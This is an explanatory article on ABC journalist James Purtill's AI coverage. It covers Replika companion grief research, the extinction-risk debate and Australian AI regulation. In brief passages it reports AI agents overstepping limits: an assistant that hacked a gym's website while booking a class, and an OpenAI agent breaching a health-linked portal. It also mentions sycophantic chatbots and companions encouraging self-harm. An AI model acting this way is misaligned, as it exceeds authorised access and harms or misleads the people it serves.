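# James Purtill's ABC reporting on AI risk, safety and policy

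## James Purtill and his work at the ABC

James Purtill is an Australian journalist who reports on technology for the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the national public broadcaster. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of several subjects he covers. His articles about it discuss chatbots, the harm AI systems already do, the 2023 warning by researchers and company heads that AI could drive humanity extinct, and the rules Australia might make. Technology reporters often write explainers, which are news articles that describe how something works or what a dispute is about, usually through interviews with experts.

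The Australian policy journal Pearls and Irritations, in *James Purtill* (2024), described Purtill as the ABC's "award-winning online technology reporter", whose subjects included AI, social media, solar panels and electric vehicles. He was a reporter at triple j Hack and ABC News before he joined ABC Science, according to the same note.

ABC News, Hack and ABC Science are all part of the ABC. ABC News is its general newsroom. Hack is a half-hour current affairs program broadcast on weekday afternoons on triple j, the ABC's youth radio station. It began in 2004 and mixes interviews, listeners' calls and reports from regional Australia for an audience aged 18 to 24. ABC Science is the specialist science unit, and its work follows from a purpose in the ABC's corporate plan of promoting science (ABC, 2020). Science journalists at the ABC write for its website and also appear on air. Episode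 notes for *The Science Show*, the ABC's 50-year-old radio program, list reporters covering space flight, air travel and skincare, often as guests of the science editor, Jonathan Webb, on a short podcast called Lab Notes.

Purtill was one of those guests in February 2026, when he appeared as "technology reporter" on the ABC's *The surprising history of the backyard sprinkler* (2026), an eleven-minute episode about the tinkerers who invented garden sprinklers and whether a drying country can keep using them. So he still held the technology job early that year, and he covered much besides computers.

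Purtill was one of eleven finalists for Best Consumer Technology Journalist at the 2024 Lizzies, Australia's annual awards for information technology journalism (The Lizzies, *Announcing finalists for the 22nd annual Samsung IT Journalism Awards*). The list of finalists doesn't include their articles, so it is unclear from the list how much his AI coverage counted. ABC News won the award for best title that year (The Lizzies, *David Swan and ABC News take home Lizzies gold*, 2024).

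In November 2025 Purtill was a runner-up for the UNSW Press Bragg Prize, which is awarded for short non-fiction about science for general readers. The University of New South Wales announced the result in *Journey down the rabbit hole of PhD acknowledgements wins UNSW Press Bragg* (Menezes, 2025). Tabitha Carvan won the first prize of $7,000 for an essay on the thanks that doctoral students write in their theses. Purtill and Angus Dalton received $1,500 each, Purtill for "Air conditioning quietly changed Australian life in just a few decades". The trade paper Books+Publishing reported a shortlist of six, all printed in the anthology *The Best Australian Science Writing 2025*. Purtill's article is not about AI, but like the sprinkler episode, it deals with how a household machine spreads and changes the way people live.

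### Impartiality and a reporter's views

The law governing the ABC, Purtill's employer, is relevant to understanding his views on AI. The broadcaster operates under the *Australian Broadcasting Corporation Act 1983* (Federal Register of Legislation, February 2022 compilation). Section 6 of the Act, the ABC's Charter, sets out its functions, which include providing programs that inform, entertain and educate, and "digital media services", which cover an online reporter's articles. The ABC's governing Board consists of the managing director, a chairperson, a staff-elected director and four to six others.

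Section 8 requires the Board to maintain the ABC's independence and integrity and to ensure that it gathers and presents news accurately and impartially, as judged by "the recognized standards of objective journalism". The Board must also consider any statement of government policy that a minister sends it on matters relevant to the ABC's functions. A later subsection prevents anyone from enforcing these duties in court. They take practical effect through the ABC's own editorial rules, including Standard 4.1, which calls for "due impartiality" in gathering and presenting news. *Tingle Bells*, a University of Technology Sydney commentary, links this standard to the ABC's funding, arguing that because every Australian funds the broadcaster, it should not align itself, or appear to align itself, with any political, commercial or personal interest.

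Much of the meaning of "due impartiality" depends on the word "due". In *Australian Broadcasting Corporation Amendment (Fair and Balanced) Bill 2017*, which explains the rules to members of parliament, Don Arthur of the Parliamentary Library (2018) quotes the four hallmarks of impartiality in the ABC's Code of Practice as it then stood: balance should follow the weight of evidence, people should be treated fairly, reporters should keep an open mind, and the main perspectives on a disputed matter should each be heard "over time". Under the Code, impartiality does not require equal time for every perspective. Arthur traces the idea of due impartiality to the 1977 Annan report on British broadcasting, which held that it was neither "mathematical balance" nor indifference, and to the 1981 Dix report, which took up the argument in Australia and led to the present Act.

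In 2017 the government introduced a bill to add the words "fair" and "balanced" to the ABC Board's statutory duty, as part of a deal with Pauline Hanson's One Nation party. Supporters said the bill would only write existing policy into law. The ABC and other critics said that "balanced", standing alone in a statute, would invite demands for false balance, in which a reporter presents a weak case and a strong one as equals. The 2022 compilation of the Act still did not include the words.

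Members of the public can complain to the ABC. When Arthur wrote, complaints went first to an ABC unit that was separate from the program makers. Complainants who were not satisfied with the answer, or who received none within 60 days, could then go to the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the broadcasting regulator. In 2016–17 the ABC investigated 2,348 complaint issues and upheld 163, or 6.9 per cent. Breaches of impartiality confirmed by the regulator were rarer. A finding in September 2017 was the first since 2011, though another followed within months.

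These rules limit how a reporter can express views. A columnist can simply assert that AI companies are reckless or that their critics are hysterical, but Purtill's views show mainly in the questions he asks, the people he quotes and the conclusions he reaches. He can conclude that the evidence favours one side, because the ABC's standard of balance follows the weight of evidence. The opinions he quotes belong to the people who voiced them, and headlines are often written by editors. A single article isn't a fair sample either. Under the Code, the ABC should present a range of perspectives over time, so an article in which every expert leans one way may comply if the ABC has covered the other side elsewhere.

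The weight-of-evidence rule is harder to apply to AI than to most subjects. Present-day harms from AI, such as fraud, sexual abuse imagery and discrimination, leave familiar kinds of evidence, such as victims, court files and regulators' counts. Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, has no past cases to count. A reporter covering it has to weigh arguments, laboratory results and the forecasts of experts who disagree with one another, and the choice of experts can determine the article's tone. A critic could cite the rule to fault an ABC reporter either for treating extinction as a fringe worry or for treating it as an established danger.

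Policy stories raise a different difficulty, because the ABC is reporting on the government that funds it. The Board's duty to protect the ABC's independence is meant for such stories. The main case in Purtill's field is mandatory guardrails, the binding duties that the Australian government proposed in 2024 for developers and users of high-risk AI. The newsletter The Weekly Cybers reported that the government's later National AI Plan had abandoned them.

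Since mid-2026 the ABC has also been a customer of the AI industry. ABU's *ABC Expands AI Adoption with New Editorial Safeguards* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union, reports that the ABC chose Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, as its main AI tool for staff, beginning with a pilot of 100 employees. A separate trial uses AI to turn regional radio bulletins into online articles. In *ABC will trial using AI for journalism*, the media researcher Koskie (2026) treats this as a change of position after earlier caution, and notes that the ABC is willing to use AI for further tasks. The contract gives readers a reason to watch how the ABC covers Anthropic, though it does not show that anyone has softened a story. In late August 2026 the ABC published a report, based on internal emails, on the scale of the company's plans in Australia, which is reassuring as far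 as one story can be.

### A second reporter on the subject

Cam Wilson wrote that report. In May 2026 the ABC made him its national AI tech reporter, a new position. According to Mediaweek's *ABC appoints Crikey's Cam Wilson as national AI tech reporter* (2026), Wilson had spent five years at the news site Crikey, and the job covers how Australians use AI as well as the companies, institutions and policy decisions that shape it. In *After five long years*, Wilson told newsletter subscribers that, as far as he knew, it was the only reporting role of its kind in the country.

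The new post overlaps with subjects that Purtill had covered. The ABC stories that Wilson lists on his website for July and August 2026 include one on a police trial of AI surveillance, one on an AI assistant that hacked a gym's website while trying to book a class, and one arguing that Australia was unprepared for a "rogue AI". An AI story on the ABC's website since May 2026 may therefore be Wilson's as easily as Purtill's, and the byline is the only way to tell. But the ABC added Wilson's position, and nothing in the announcements suggests that he replaced Purtill or that Purtill has stopped covering AI. It would be hard to cover technology in 2026 without covering AI.

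### How the chatbots work

ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into numbers. The model is a long calculation on those numbers, with billions of adjustable values called parameters, and it produces a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" a probability of 90 per cent and "Sydney" 4 per cent. Training compares these predictions with the token that actually came next. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 0.1 if the text continued with "Canberra" and about 3.2 if it continued with "Sydney". The training program then shifts all the parameters very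 slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the parameters hold a great deal of grammar, fact and habits of reasoning, because all of these improve the predictions.

To write a reply, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. After the first round of training, a model only continues text. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations, on people's ratings of competing answers and, in recent systems, on mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. Many chatbots can also search the web. Two well-known faults stem from this process. Likely sentences can be false, and a falsehood that a chatbot invents and presents confidently is usually called a hallucination. *How to get the most from AI*, from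 the news agency Australian Associated Press (AAP), warns that chatbots routinely fabricate sources and quotations. People also tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on ratings can produce flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, warned in 2026 that sycophantic chatbots could draw children into harmful conversations.

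Sycophancy matters most in companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or romantic partners. Replika, the subject of one of Purtill's reports, is the best-known example. Users of ordinary chatbots want answers, which they can sometimes check, but users of companions want attention, so a chatbot that always agrees may seem to be working well. Deepfakes, which are images, videos or voice recordings made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen, can harm people who have never used an AI system.

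## Reporting on chatbots, AI hype and present-day harms

In 2023 the ABC reported on Replika users who were grieving after an update abruptly changed how their chatbot companions behaved. Purtill probably wrote the report, but his byline is unconfirmed. A summary on a games-industry site, 80 Level's *Replika Users Say They Formed Emotional Attachments to AI Chatbots*, credits only the ABC. The report is therefore weaker evidence of Purtill's approach than a signed article would be.

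### The Replika update

The American company Luka released the chatbot Replika in 2017 and promoted it as a companion for people who had faced rejection. Basic conversation was free. Subscribers, who paid US$19.99 a month, or less on longer plans, could make the chatbot their partner or spouse. They could also use erotic role-play, in which the chatbot flirted and exchanged sexual messages with them.

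On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Luka, which makes Replika, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users, not only Italians. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". According to Fortune (2024), the company made the change because some users had complained about the flirting. Both accounts could be true, though the timing suggests that the regulator's order was decisive.

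Users complained on social media that their companions had become "hollow and scripted". The ABC interviewed some of them about Replika before and after the update. According to 80 Level, the article acknowledged that some readers might mock the idea of intimacy with an AI, but concluded from the interviews that these people felt real sorrow at losing a cherished companion.

The ABC's expert was Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at the University of New South Wales and the author of a 2021 book on artificial intimacy. Brooks explained that Replika remembers details such as a user's name and preferences, which makes people feel heard and gives them the impression that the chatbot shares their emotions. He also argued that if a company tells customers its chatbot is a good friend and will help their mental health, it is unethical to suddenly take the chatbot away, because some of them will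 have come to rely on it.

Brooks wrote about the update himself in 2023, and *AI Gossip* (2025), a paper on chatbots that pass on information about their users, quotes the Replika users in his article. One compared the change to being in love with someone who "got a damn lobotomy". The comparison describes a companion who is still there but is no longer the same person, and later researchers built their explanation of the grief around that idea.

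### Reddit posts before and after

Interviews with individuals can't show how common the grief is, so De Freitas and colleagues looked at Reddit, where the reaction was so strong that moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The researchers collected the archived posts for January and February 2023 from every community with "replika" in its name. They divided the 12,793 posts, by 3,784 users, into those from before and after 3 February. A program trained on 198 million tweets then labelled each post positive, negative or neutral.

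After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day and positive posts from about 24 to 60. Much of the increase came from people posting more overall, since the daily total rose from 93 to 374. The negative share is a fairer measure, and it rose from roughly 25 per cent to 38 per cent and stayed high for nearly a month. The researchers also checked two periods without such a change, and the negative share fell in both, by about one percentage point over the same dates in 2022 and by about four points after a different Replika update in June 2023. A seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is therefore an unlikely explanation.

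The evidence on mental health is thinner. A search for phrases such as "I feel alone" matched 4 posts before the update and 63 after it, a rise from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of all posts. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle, though 32 blamed changes in Replika. Posts containing "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Many users were angry in the way customers usually are when they lose something they paid for.

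The sadness was more than annoyance. When the researchers read 100 of the posts their software had labelled sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing the companion altogether. Joyful posts had also increased unexpectedly, but most of these were jokes, irony, fond memories or tips for getting around the new filter.

People who post about Replika on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users, and comparing posts over time cannot prove what caused a change in mood. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Each participant imagined an update that either left their companion the same or made it turn cold and reject their company. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. On a scale up to 100, participants whose companion stayed the same rated how much they expected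 to mourn at about 8. Those whose companion turned cold averaged 51, or 39 if they could go back.

Luka had offered such a choice on 24 March 2023, when it let people who had signed up before February return to their original companions, with erotic role-play restored. The experiment suggests that this would have helped but not fully repaired the damage, although it measured how people expected to feel, which may differ from how they would actually feel.

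Another experiment, with 302 users, shows that changes other than the loss of sexual content can also hurt. Some participants imagined an upgraded companion that could talk to thousands more people at once and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them. They agreed that the new version was technically better, but their average mourning score was 40, compared with 14 for people whose companion had not changed. An upgrade that only improved the companion's grasp of language produced a score of 21. This supports Brooks's view of the company's responsibility and extends it to updates that engineers regard as improvements, since users may still feel betrayed by them.

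### How close the relationships are

The same researchers surveyed 101 Replika users from Reddit about their relationships. On average, these users felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, were more satisfied with the relationship and expected more support from it. They rated only a close family member higher. In a second survey, 120 users imagined losing various things for good. Their mourning scores averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand.

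These striking results come from an unusual group. Three-quarters of the first sample were men. Participants also felt about as close to their colleagues as to apps and brands, and the researchers took this as a sign that participants might be more reclusive than average. Replika's chief executive helped distribute the second survey through the company's channels. The surveys describe committed users well, the people the ABC interviewed, but they offer little evidence about someone who tries the app for a week.

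A more recent paper, *Digital Companionship* (2025), studied users of the general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT as well as users of Replika. About a third reported negative consequences, including shame. A 32-year-old man would not tell his family and friends about his relationship with Replika because "They would think I am crazy." The ABC had anticipated this mockery in its report. A third of users described more serious distress, such as fear that the chatbot could see medical or banking details they had never given it, and three Replika users had disturbing experiences during role-play. Yet users also said that the chatbots helped them change habits they had struggled to change alone. Some felt obliged to protect their companion's memories, though they stopped short of treating it as conscious.

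*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76 per cent showed light to moderate dependence on a questionnaire. In another survey, of 827 companion users, people widely recognised the risk of becoming dependent. The review also cites two analyses of Replika forums, which found accounts of harassment, verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm, and of chatbots that expressed intense needs and made demands on their users. However, the review looked specifically for reports of harm, and its figures do not show that the chatbots caused it. Lonely or distressed people may be more likely to seek out a companion. De Freitas and colleagues raise this objection to earlier studies of dependence, and also cite research in which companions reduced loneliness.

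Companies have continued to change and close these products. Soulmate AI, a rival app, shut down in September 2023. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review by relationship researchers, lists other ways to lose a companion, including bankruptcy, legal trouble, a broken device and a subscription the user can no longer afford. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, found complaints about filters and company policies in nine communities and unhappiness with updates in six. Many of those communities were for users of Character.AI, another companion service. One user wished it would go "back at how it used to be".

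The ABC report's main finding, that the grief was real, fits the later evidence, and the problem Brooks identified was not limited to one app. The research found that grief was common among devoted users, but that refund demands were more common than signs of a mental health crisis. Nobody has established how a typical user reacted.

### Testing claims about AI hype

Journalists who explained ChatGPT to the public after its release in November 2022 also had to decide how much of the excitement was justified. Anyone who told readers then that the technology would soon stall was wrong. It is an open question whether Purtill was too sceptical or too credulous, since answering it would require a dated prediction under his own byline.

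Better models do not, however, refute scepticism about what a company promises. Luka offered Replika as a mental health tool and as a companion that would not reject its user. The update broke that promise, and would have done so however intelligent the chatbot was. Brooks's warning about apparent empathy may matter more as models improve, because a more fluent chatbot with a longer memory can sustain the illusion of empathy more easily.

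### Deepfakes and the Lambie story

Replika's users knew they were talking to a machine, but deepfakes cause harm when people don't know that what they see or hear is fake. Devi Mallal and Matt Martino, not Purtill, made a prominent ABC story about deepfakes for ABC News Verify in February 2025. They used AI to clone the voice of Australian senator Jacqui Lambie, with her agreement. The interactive story let the audience hear the cloned voice and showed how easily someone could make a convincing fake.

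The story was a finalist for innovation in digital media at the 2025 Walkley Awards, Australia's national journalism prizes, according to the ADM+S Centre's *ABC's deepfake election news story finalist in Walkley Award for Digital Media* (2025). Mallal is also a researcher at the centre. Such a demonstration is strong evidence that cloning a politician's voice is easy, but showing that the recording would change anyone's vote would require evidence about what voters heard, whether they believed it and what they then did.

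## Reporting on extinction warnings and Australian AI rules

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. An Australian report the next day, The New Daily's *Artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction* (2023), put the number of signatories at more than 350.

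The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short. According to the preamble, experts could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a brief text might open the discussion. The one-sentence statement contains no probability or date, and no explanation of how extinction would happen or which laws might prevent it. People as different as Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben could therefore sign it, but reporters had to find out what each signatory meant.

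No independent source confirms that Purtill wrote about the statement. The ABC did cover the subject, publishing an article in July 2023 on p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. That article came from Background Briefing, the ABC's investigative radio program. An essay on p(doom) also appeared in *The Best Australian Science Writing 2024*, a year before the same series printed Purtill's article on air conditioning. Neither piece has a confirmed connection with him.

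### What p(doom) measures

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace a frequently cited p(doom) of 5 per cent to a survey of machine-learning researchers. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent probability that AI with human-level intelligence could lead to outcomes such as human extinction.

Some prominent people give higher figures, several of which appear in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 per cent within three decades, according to Snoswell, Shafiabady and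 colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*

These estimates are not directly comparable. The survey figure assumes that human-level AI arrives, and Amodei's covers disasters that some people would survive. The time limits matter too. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, while 10 per cent over thirty years is about 0.35 per cent a year. A headline that puts two such "10 per cent" estimates side by side hides this threefold difference. Axios notes that people in a laboratory can use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The public hears it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

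### Does the warning distract from present-day harms?

Australian academics objected to the statement almost immediately. Tim Miller, then co-director of the University of Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics, told the trade magazine Information Age that it was "ridiculous" to treat AI on the same level as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. He argued that those dangers could strike tomorrow, whereas a superintelligent AI with its own goals was speculative. He also said the warning distracted from threats posed by existing models, whose harms fall mostly on poorer people and people of colour. Companies, he added, had a commercial motive to exaggerate their technology's power. The magazine cited Robodebt as an example of harm. This illegal Australian government program hurt large numbers of welfare recipients by using a simple algorithm with too little human judgement.

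Several researchers at RMIT University in Melbourne made the same case in the university's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*. Lisa Given, a professor of information sciences, said such statements drew attention away from tools that screen job applicants against biased data, use copyrighted work without consent or enable image-based abuse. Matthew Warren, director of a cyber security centre there, thought the hype distracted from global warming and famine, and worried more about authoritarian states building autonomous weapons. Matt Duckham, a professor of geospatial sciences, expected many of AI's disruptions to be harmful but none to be apocalyptic.

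The Australian National University philosopher Seth Lazar and two colleagues made a more careful case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They accepted that future AI might wipe out humanity but denied that preventing this was the most urgent task. They expected a reckless or malicious person using AI to become dangerous well before an AI acting alone. They also feared that rules aimed at rogue AI would entrench the companies whose leaders had signed the extinction warning. Their central argument was that if the signatories believed current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres. If they thought the danger was distant, harms already under way should come first.

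Lazar and colleagues believed most signatories held the second view, which was a fair reading in 2023. That view does not fit Hubinger's estimate of over 10 per cent within a decade. The argument from urgency is much weaker against such an estimate, but the other half of the dilemma is harder to answer, because Hubinger works for a company that is still building more powerful models.

Supporters of the statement replied that governments could deal with both kinds of risk. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in the original press release that the world had to address both the harm AI was already doing and the risk that future systems would threaten human existence. Simon Goldstein, a signatory then at the Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the biggest difference between AI and the other threats was that AI was "completely unregulated". He wanted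 regulators to watch for dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deceiving users, persuading people to change their beliefs and making complex plans. Some of these abilities can hurt people now, so testing for them could help reduce both present and future risks.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compared AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers' warnings about the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000, though its engineers thought the real risk was nearer one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price took that as a very crude upper limit on acceptable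 risk for a technology that could kill everyone. On this reasoning, calling extinction speculative is not nearly enough to dismiss it, and a critic must show that it is extremely unlikely.

One objection is that the principle would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price answered that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. That seems right, but a government that takes extinction seriously on this principle still has to work out how much to spend and which measures would help. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued for dealing with more urgent harms first because money and expert time are finite. Price argued that this scarcity instead favours a joint approach, since separate specialist efforts waste resources. In *AI might pose a risk to humanity* (2024), Simon Longstaff, the head of Australia's Ethics Centre, also supported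 addressing both, calling for urgent debate about existential risk while insisting that economic and political questions could not wait.

### Testing the objection

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether extinction stories make readers care less about other harms. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

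Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than concern about extinction. In the second experiment, readers of extinction headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop was just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and a third experiment with 4,800 people did not reproduce it.

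This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that a frightening story pushes other worries out of a reader's mind. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of repeated coverage, and it doesn't show where money and official effort go. A person can worry about two risks at once more easily than a parliamentary committee can investigate both in limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open.

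The claim that extinction talk serves the industry is also harder to establish than it looks. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), critics must show that investment and hype increased, that talk of extinction caused the increase, and that the increase drew effort away from current harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's release caused both the investment and the fear. Miller may still be right about the companies' motives, but a motive to exaggerate does not make a warning false, and many signatories were academics with no AI product to sell.

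### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 The Conversation, a website for articles by academics, asked five experts in Australia whether AI posed an existential risk, and three said no. Aaron Snoswell, of Queensland University of Technology, said no because he thought current systems were brittle pattern-matchers and the danger came from human choices about them. Niusha Shafiabady, of the Australian Catholic University, said yes because she thought AI's growing capability made large-scale misuse more likely and could erode human control. Simon Coghlan, of the University of Melbourne, repeated the objection that talk of superintelligence might distract from other dangers, to which he added climate change.

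The three-to-two vote exaggerates the disagreement. Seyedali Mirjalili, of Torrens University Australia, answered yes but was more concerned about people destroying civilisation with AI than about AI taking over. Snoswell gave similar reasoning for answering no. They differed partly over whether a catastrophe that people cause with AI counts as a risk from AI.

The sceptics Miller, Duckham and Snoswell all relied to some extent on the idea that language models merely predict words and so could not become dangerous in this way. That argument has not held up, because models still produce text by prediction but have become capable anyway. Coghlan and the computer scientist Cohney examined the two camps in *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?* (2023). A later version from the University of Melbourne acknowledges that AI can finish in minutes tasks that would take a skilled professional a full day.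 Distraction and corporate power remain serious concerns, because neither depends on AI being weak.

The argument reached a far larger public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, Axios reported. Hubinger backed Coxon and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. Some observers saw a blunder, while others suspected marketing by a company about to sell shares, much as Miller had in 2023. On 10 September, *ABC Sydney Drive* discussed the warnings with the technology journalist Leigh Stark and asked whether extinction within five years was likely (Stark, 2026).

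### Australian rules

Australian AI policy changed direction twice in three years, but no source credits Purtill with a report on its main steps. Where related ABC stories have an available byline, someone else wrote them. Wilson wrote the "rogue AI" story, and the Australian Greens' *Artificial Intelligence is a Dangerous Oxymoron* credits Ange Lavoipierre with a November 2025 story about deepfake law.

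The government consulted the public on AI in 2023. Its response of 17 January 2024 conceded that existing laws probably did not prevent AI-related harms, according to Research Professional News' *Australia will strengthen law for "high-risk" applications of artificial intelligence*. The minister, Ed Husic, promised stronger guardrails. In The Wire's *The Dangerous Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety said Husic had dismissed the group's warnings about extinction as "darkly negative".

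In September 2024 the Australian Government released *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), its proposal for mandatory guardrails. According to the science news service Scimex, the proposal defined high-risk AI, set out ten guardrails and three options for putting them into law, and came out with a voluntary standard for businesses. Davis (2024) explained in an article for the University of Technology Sydney that most of the guardrails concerned accountability, transparency, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties are better suited to problems such as a biased hiring tool than to an AI that escapes human control.

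Support then weakened. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails in 2025, and the governing Labor Party divided over them, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*. Tim Ayres, who had replaced Husic that May, preferred lighter regulation. The Australian Government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, cites consumer law, enforceable online safety codes and criminal offences for deepfakes. Two legal academics, Bello y Villarino and Fraser, called this "wait and see" and criticised it for leaving courts, agencies and businesses to fit old laws to new technology. The research centre ADM+S pointed out that the government had not acknowledged that the plan contradicted its earlier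 position.

The plan's main addition was the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced systems and advises the rest of government. The government had announced it in November 2025 as a partner to existing regulators, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025). ADM+S put its budget at only $29.9 million. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* reported that by mid-2026 the institute had begun testing frontier systems and finished a project on the risks of several AI agents interacting. Of these measures, the institute comes closest to addressing the concerns in the 2023 statement.

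Parliament moved faster on sexual deepfakes. A federal law of August 2024 targeted sexually explicit deepfakes shared without consent, but wider protections were still missing in late 2025, according to an article on the website of independent MP Kate Chaney (2025). A bill in November 2025 would have let deepfake victims sue for emotional harm. The government has also been working on a ban on "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

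In mid-2026 the government turned back towards AI-specific rules. The law firm Lander & Rogers describes a proposed framework of standards, a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department and plans for a "digital duty of care". Federal parliament set up a joint committee on AI in August. The committee sent early advice to the prime minister in a letter on 12 October. This followed an OpenAI agent's breach in June of a web portal linked to the health system, which the public did not learn about until September. The committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised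 for the breach and said the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

*'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026), in The Queenslander, reported that one senator was worried about political interference after claims that the government had vetted the inquiry's letter. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Guardian that the committee should have asked Kwon harder questions. When Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, its deputy chair, Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied them, according to Brookes's *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (2026). The final report, published in November, made more than 40 recommendations, none of which the government has to adopt. They include a new safety regulator and payments to copyright holders, according to Dynamic Business'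 *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.
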